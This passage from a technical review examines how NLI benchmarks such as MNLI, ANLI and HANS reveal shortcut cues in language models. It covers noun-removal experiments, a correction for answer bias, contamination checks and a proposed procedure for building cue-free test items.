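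With ordinary training, BERT's answers agreed with the targeted cue 90% of the time and with the hidden cue 75% of the time, where 50% would mean no influence. After training with product of experts, agreement with the targeted cue fell to about 50%, but agreement with the hidden cue rose to 100%. Accuracy on examples without either cue rose only from 67.6% to 70.1%. Real datasets are less controlled, but Ravichander and colleagues show why a higher score on a challenge set for one cue can't establish that a model has stopped using shortcuts.

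### Comparing attributions across datasets

Ravuru and Srivastava briefly describe a 2022 method by Tianlu Wang and colleagues that compares attributions across datasets. An attribution is a score for how much a word contributes to a model's prediction. If a word matters a great deal on one dataset but not on another for the same task, the model may be using a cue that exists only in the first.

Comparing attributions across two datasets doesn't require edited examples, so no judge is needed to check their labels. But at least one of the datasets has to be free of the cue. SNLI and MNLI would be a poor choice for finding the negation shortcut, because both contain that cue. Negation would probably receive high attributions on both, which would make it look like a genuine part of the task. Removing the cue from an example tests the model without a second dataset.

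ContractNLI, with its fixed list of hypotheses, would be a better reference for SNLI, but it would also make valid cues more likely to be mistaken for spurious ones. For example, "outdoors" could look spurious merely because contracts rarely mention the outdoors, even where a model uses the word correctly to interpret a photo caption.

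## Using the pairs on language models with unknown training data

People now often use a language model by prompting it, which means describing the task in words, perhaps with a few examples, and reading its answer. Nobody has trained such a model on one corpus of the pair in order to test it on the other, so subtracting its MNLI score from its SNLI score gives only the difference between two test scores, not a source drop. The terms "in distribution" and "out of distribution" also become unclear, because the model learned from a huge collection of text that its developer usually hasn't published, and outsiders can't tell how close either corpus is to that collection.

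The training data may even contain the test examples. SNLI, MNLI and QQP have been online with their labels for about a decade, so a model might answer correctly because it saw the answer during training.

The prompt also affects the score. Madaan and colleagues found that Llama and Mistral models did poorly on most NLI tests without an example in the prompt, and much better with one. One example can hardly teach a model what entailment is, so the low scores probably had more to do with the answer format, a choice of letters. A prompt can also make a model favour one answer whatever the input.

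### ANLI, a corpus written to fool models

Comparing MNLI with a corpus that has fewer cues is a useful way to find out whether cues help a prompted model. *Adversarial NLI* describes an attempt to collect such a corpus, called ANLI.

1. A writer gets a premise and a label, and writes a hypothesis to fit.
2. A model labels the pair, and the writer sees the probability it gives to each label.
3. If the model is right, the writer tries again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later ones.
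4. If the model is wrong, two other people label the pair, and a third breaks a tie. Only pairs whose label they confirm can enter the development and test sets.
5. After each round, the makers train a stronger model on the new data and start again.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model to fool | BERT | several RoBERTas | several stronger RoBERTas |
| Source of premises | Wikipedia | Wikipedia | Wikipedia, news, fiction, speech, how-to guides and others |
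| Training pairs | 16,946 | 45,460 | 100,459 |
| Test pairs | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| Average attempts | 3.4 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Confirmed model errors | 18.3% | 8.1% | 8.6% |

ANLI is partly tailored to the models it was meant to fool. The BERT model from the first round scores 0% on that round's test set by construction, while a RoBERTa trained on the same data scores 47.6%. This tailoring matters less for newer models, which weren't the target. But ANLI's premises are much longer than MNLI's and contain many facts about real people and places, so a difference in a model's scores on the two corpora need not come from cues.

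### Removing the nouns

In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) tested eight large language models on MNLI and ANLI. They removed words that a person would need to solve the task and measured how much of each model's accuracy remained. *NLI Data Sanity Check* (2021) had applied the same test to models trained on NLI data.

Removing the nouns from the premise "A woman is playing a guitar on stage" and the hypothesis "A woman is not playing a guitar" leaves "A is playing a on" and "A is not playing a". A model might still answer "contradiction" because it memorized the original pair during training, or because it associates "not" with that label. It might also compare the two texts and make a reasonable guess, since what is left of one negates what is left of the other. Accuracy above chance on texts without nouns therefore doesn't prove that a model uses a shortcut.

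They measured the share of above-chance performance that a model keeps, which they call $R$:

$$R = 100 \cdot \frac{s_{\text{pert}} - c}{s_{\text{clean}} - c}.$$

Here $s_{\text{clean}}$ is the accuracy on the intact pairs, $s_{\text{pert}}$ the accuracy after the change, and $c$ is chance, which is one third for three labels. A model that loses nothing has an $R$ of 100, and one that falls to chance has an $R$ of 0. RoBERTa, which they trained on MNLI for comparison, scored 87.8% on intact pairs and 72.8% without nouns, so

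$$R = 100 \cdot \frac{72.8 - 33.3}{87.8 - 33.3} = 100 \cdot \frac{39.5}{54.5} \approx 72.$$

### Correcting for a favourite answer

Removing words also made the models favour one answer. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave its most common answer to 52% of intact MNLI pairs and to 87% of pairs without nouns. Muse Glimmer 30B gave one answer to 96% of the pairs without nouns. Such a model may still partly distinguish contradictions from other pairs, but its accuracy won't show this.

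To correct for this, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis used the score $s_i(y)$ that a model gives to answer $y$ for item $i$, which is the log-probability of the answer word. They subtracted the average score of that answer over all $n$ items,

$$\tilde s_i(y) = s_i(y) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} s_j(y),$$

and took the answer with the highest result. Suppose "neutral" averages −0.2 and "contradiction" averages −2.0. For one pair the model gives −0.3 to "neutral" and −1.5 to "contradiction", so its plain answer is "neutral". After the correction the scores are −0.1 and +0.5, and the answer is "contradiction", because the model found that answer unusually likely for this pair.

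The correction makes a big difference. By plain accuracy, DeepSeek keeps 22% of its above-chance performance on MNLI when the nouns are removed, but by corrected accuracy it keeps 49%. The correction matters for Muse Glimmer even on intact MNLI pairs, where its plain accuracy is 67.2% and the published figures imply a corrected accuracy of about 82%.

The method doesn't use the correct labels, but it works best when they are about equally common, as in MNLI and ANLI. In QQP, 63% of pairs are non-duplicates, so a preference for that answer is justified, and subtracting the average would remove it. Using a sample with equal numbers of each label avoids this problem.

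### What the models kept

The table shows accuracy on intact pairs and $R$ after two changes, all as percentages. The ANLI figures are averages over the three rounds. $R$ comes from corrected scores except for RoBERTa, Mistral and Grok.

| | MNLI, intact | ANLI, intact | MNLI, no nouns | ANLI, no nouns | MNLI, no premise | ANLI, no premise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RoBERTa (trained on NLI) | 87.8 | 56.1 | 72 | 24 | – | – |
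| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9 | 75.2 | 63 | 29 | 27 | 15 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 89.3 | 61.6 | 70 | 19 | 39 | 30 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 88.8 | 51.4 | 68 | 14 | 32 | 24 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 67.2 | 55.6 | 47 | 25 | 17 | 32 |
| GPT-4o | 81.5 | 71.4 | 56 | 26 | 26 | 37 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2 | 57.7 | 49 | 25 | 29 | 33 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7 | 63.6 | 36 | 23 | – | – |
| Grok 4.7 (reasons first) | 71.8 | 77.9 | 43 | 38 | – | – |

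When the nouns are removed, the systems that answer directly keep 36% to 72% on MNLI and 14% to 29% on ANLI. The gap remains when the words are in random order, though it is somewhat narrower for all six models with corrected scores. With random word order, both OLMo models keep 52% on MNLI and 2% on ANLI.

The ANLI percentages are rough because the models start closer to chance on that dataset. OLMo 3 7B is only 14 points above chance on the third round, so an error of one point in its score without nouns shifts $R$ by seven points. With sampling error alone, its average of 14% could be anywhere from about 5% to 23%. That range is still far below its 68% on MNLI, but it includes the larger OLMo model's 19%, which therefore isn't evidence of an advantage.

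Talman and Chatzikyriakidis attribute the gap between MNLI and ANLI to cues in MNLI. If cues in the hypothesis fully explained the gap, models should also keep more of their performance on MNLI than on ANLI when the premise is missing. The last two columns show that three of the six models do, but Muse Glimmer, GPT-4o and DeepSeek keep more on ANLI.

This may be because a model can check some ANLI hypotheses against facts it learned in training. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis found something similar with BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions paired with passages of evidence. Without the evidence, five models kept 64% to 89% of their above-chance performance on the yes/no questions, measured by how well they ranked "yes" cases above "no" cases. A simple classifier could not predict the answers from the questions, so the models were probably using biology they had learned in training. MNLI's advantage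 without nouns may also depend on what remains of the premise, for example through word overlap with the hypothesis, which a hypothesis-only test can't detect.

### Had the models seen the test?

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis looked for contamination, meaning test items in the training data, in three ways.

The first test was to hide a word and ask Qwen3.8-27B to fill it in. The model recovered the exact word in 56% of MNLI items, but mostly by copying it from the other sentence of the pair. When only words that didn't occur elsewhere in the item were hidden, the figure fell to 29%, about the same as for ANLI. Anyone who runs this test on sentence pairs needs that restriction, or high word overlap will look like memorisation.

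The second check measures the probability a model assigns to the least likely words in an item, which should be higher if the model was trained on that text. OLMo 3 32B assigned these words the highest probabilities in the first two rounds of ANLI, but Qwen showed no such pattern.

The third is the most direct. The OLMo developers publish their training data, so Talman and Chatzikyriakidis could search an earlier version of it for exact runs of 13 words. They found 72% of the premises in ANLI's first round and 21% of MNLI's. The ANLI premises are Wikipedia passages, so these matches show that OLMo had seen the source text, not the test items. Hypotheses exist only in the benchmark, and the search rarely found them. It matched 18 of the 448 MNLI hypotheses that were long enough to check.

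If seeing the text helped a model cope with missing words, its performance should drop less on items whose premises are in the data. In seven of 80 such comparisons, the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero. Chance alone would produce about four, and the seven differences went in both directions. This is good evidence that having seen a premise doesn't help. The evidence is weaker for having seen a whole item with its label, because the 18 such items were too few to test separately. The search also misses paraphrased copies, and it covers OLMo's data but not Qwen's or GPT-4o's.

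Madaan and colleagues got a similar result with two Llama-style models that they trained from scratch, so they knew the training data. They compared each model's score on a whole test with its score on the items that shared few or no runs of eight tokens with that data. The scores were practically the same on SNLI and MNLI. They found almost no overlap between HANS and the training data.

### New items with and without cues

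A model can't have memorised a test that didn't exist when its training ended. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis therefore built 368 new items, most with premises from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. Two language models that weren't being tested, Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-5.5, wrote hypotheses for each premise in two styles. For the first, they followed MNLI's instructions, with MNLI pairs as examples. For the second, they followed rules against the best-known cues, such as negation in contradictions.

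Fourteen volunteers then labelled the items without seeing the intended label. The final set contains only items on which every label matched the intended one and nobody reported a problem. It has 168 items in MNLI's style, 148 written without cues, and 52 natural pairs, each made from the first and current versions of a Wikipedia sentence.

The two styles differ as planned. Negations appear in 39% of the MNLI-style contradictions and in none of the cue-free ones. A hypothesis-only classifier trained on MNLI scored 54.3% on MNLI itself and 65.5% on the MNLI-style items, so the cues are somewhat stronger in those items. It scored 41.9% on the cue-free items. If their labels are about balanced, that is slightly above chance, so a few cues probably remain.

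The table gives $R$ for both styles, first without nouns and then with only nouns and verbs left, which removes words like "not", "no" and "never".

| | No nouns: MNLI style | No nouns: cue-free | Only nouns and verbs: MNLI style | Only nouns and verbs: cue-free |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 72 | 47 | 49 | 71 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 75 | 57 | 50 | 62 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 73 | 54 | 59 | 74 |
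| Muse Glimmer 30B | 54 | 45 | 50 | 68 |
| GPT-4o | 60 | 51 | 56 | 69 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53 | 49 | 46 | 70 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 52 | 37 | 42 | 68 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50 | 42 | – | – |

When nouns are removed from the text, every model retains more of its performance on the MNLI-style items. When only nouns and verbs are kept, the order reverses for all seven models tested this way, and memorisation can't explain either result.

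With so few items, the margin of error on a difference between the two styles is about 16 points. Qwen's 25-point gap is well outside that margin, but DeepSeek's 4-point gap by itself could be chance. The agreement among eight models is weaker evidence than it looks, because they all answered the same items. The change from one condition to the other is more convincing. For Qwen, the MNLI-style items go from a 25-point lead to a 22-point deficit, a swing of 47 points. The smallest swing is 22 points, for GPT-4o.

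Even a perfect reader would show part of the reversal. With only nouns and verbs left, "A woman is not playing a guitar" becomes "woman is playing guitar", which the premise entails. The model then gets the item wrong because the word that made it a contradiction is gone. So $R$ doesn't measure reliance, because removing the cue can also change the correct label. The cue-free hypotheses are also longer, so losing other words may affect them less.

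Comparing MNLI-style items only with each other avoids the difference in style. Following Gururangan and colleagues, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis used the hypothesis-only classifier to split these items into easy and hard ones. When they removed the nouns, accuracy fell 11 to 28 points less on easy items than on hard ones, and the 95% interval for this difference excluded zero for seven of the eight models. This suggests that the models use cues in the hypothesis.

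On MNLI itself, the same comparison worked only for Qwen and the two OLMo models. With nouns removed, OLMo 3 32B lost 7.5 points less on easy items, and with the premise removed, it lost 18.1 points less. GPT-4o instead lost 9.2 points more on easy items. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis can't explain this and accept that they can't rule out that the models with unknown training data memorised MNLI.

However, the models can evidently draw such inferences without cues such as "not". All eight scored between 93% and 98% on the intact cue-free items, at most five points below their scores on the MNLI-style items. The items are easy, though, since volunteers had to agree on them.

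### The model that reasons first

Grok 4.7, which reasons before it answers, seems to depart from the pattern. It does better on ANLI than on MNLI, and when nouns are removed it keeps nearly as much of its performance on ANLI (38%) as on MNLI (43%). According to the paper, every other system keeps at least twice as much on MNLI as on ANLI, but in its table Mistral, Muse Glimmer and DeepSeek keep less than twice as much. Mistral, for example, keeps 36% on MNLI and 23% on ANLI.

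Grok answered only the first 400 items of each task, which gives its 43% a margin of error of about 13 points. It also returns no answer scores, so nobody could correct for any tendency to favour one answer, and DeepSeek shows how far that can lower $R$ on MNLI. On the new items, Grok behaved like the other models, losing 22.7 points less on easy items than on hard ones. Showing that reasoning makes a difference here would take more items and more than one reasoning model.

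### Prompted models on HANS and PAWS

Prompted models have done better on HANS than BERT did, but there are few published results, and they come from older models. In *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, Min, Yang and Wein (2025) asked GPT-4o whether the hypothesis logically follows from the premise, with "Yes" or "No" as the possible answers. GPT-4o was right on 82% of HANS, both without examples and with five examples.

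They don't report accuracy for each label. An overall score of 82% could mean 82% on both halves of HANS, or 100% on entailments and 64% on non-entailments. In *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on part of MNLI. The model scored 69.6% on HANS overall, with 99.9% on entailments and 39.2% on non-entailments.

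Another experiment by Min and colleagues narrows the range for GPT-4o's accuracy on non-entailments. They added a text diagram of each sentence's meaning, showing who does what to whom. Accuracy on HANS rose from 82% to 87%, or about 1,500 more correct answers out of 30,000, and GPT-4o said "No" 1,759 more times. About 1,630 of the extra "No" answers must therefore have been right and 130 wrong. So with only the sentences, GPT-4o must have missed at least 11% of the non-entailments, and its accuracy on them was roughly between 64% and 89%. Min and colleagues warn that the diagrams make GPT-4o say "No" too often. That is true on MNLI, where accuracy fell from 91% to 75%, but on HANS nearly all the extra "No" answers were correct.

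*C2PO* (2025), a paper on reducing bias in language models, reports lower scores for the older GPT-4, 80.1% on MNLI and 65.1% on HANS. The two papers used different prompts, so the 17-point difference on HANS can't be attributed to the model. Their MNLI scores may also measure different things. A "Yes" or "No" answer can't distinguish neutral from contradiction, so Min and colleagues' 91% is presumably a two-label score, although they give chance as 33%. GPT-4o scored 81.5% in the 2026 study when asked for all three labels.

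There seem to be no PAWS scores from 2025 or 2026 for prompted models. *KurdSTS* (2025), which describes a Kurdish version of PAWS, still cites the improvement of fine-tuned BERT as evidence of the dataset's value. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (Rizwan, Haider and colleagues, 2026) reports a related test of whether a model's internal representation of a sentence is closer to that of a paraphrase or to that of a sentence that shares its words but means something else. In Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, it was often closer to that of the sentence with shared words. But a model can represent two sentences similarly and still answer a question about them correctly, so these results don't predict PAWS scores.

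There seem to be no HANS or PAWS results for the newest models either. We can't predict how those models would do from GPT-4o's errors on HANS.

### A procedure for a prompted model

These studies suggest the following way to test a prompted model for a cue such as negation.

1. Take premises from text published after the model's training data ends. Keep the items offline, and write fresh ones for later models, because a company that hosts a model receives every item in the prompt.
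2. For each premise and label, have people or an unrelated model write one hypothesis in the usual way and one without the cue, of about the same length. At least two people should label each without seeing the intended label. If one of the two hypotheses fails, drop both, so that the sets stay matched.
3. Run a hypothesis-only classifier trained on MNLI on both sets. It should clearly beat the majority baseline on the first set and stay near it on the second.
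4. Add a third set in which the cue points to the wrong label, such as entailed hypotheses that contain "not". The 2026 study has no such set, and without one a model that follows the cue blindly can look as good as a model that ignores it.
5. Score the intact items first, with equal numbers of each label and a correction for favourite answers, and report accuracy for each label. If the model gives no answer scores, report how often it gives each answer.
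6. Then remove the nouns from all the items and, separately, the function words, and compare how much the model keeps on the matched sets.
7. Repeat everything with a second prompt. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis used one per task and say that others could change the absolute scores.

The sets need to be larger than the 2026 sets. Each needs about 850 items for an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference in $R$, although matching the hypotheses by premise should reduce that number. Hosted models are cheap enough to query on sets of this size. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis paid $126 for all their queries, including those used to write the new hypotheses, so most of the money would go to people who check the labels.
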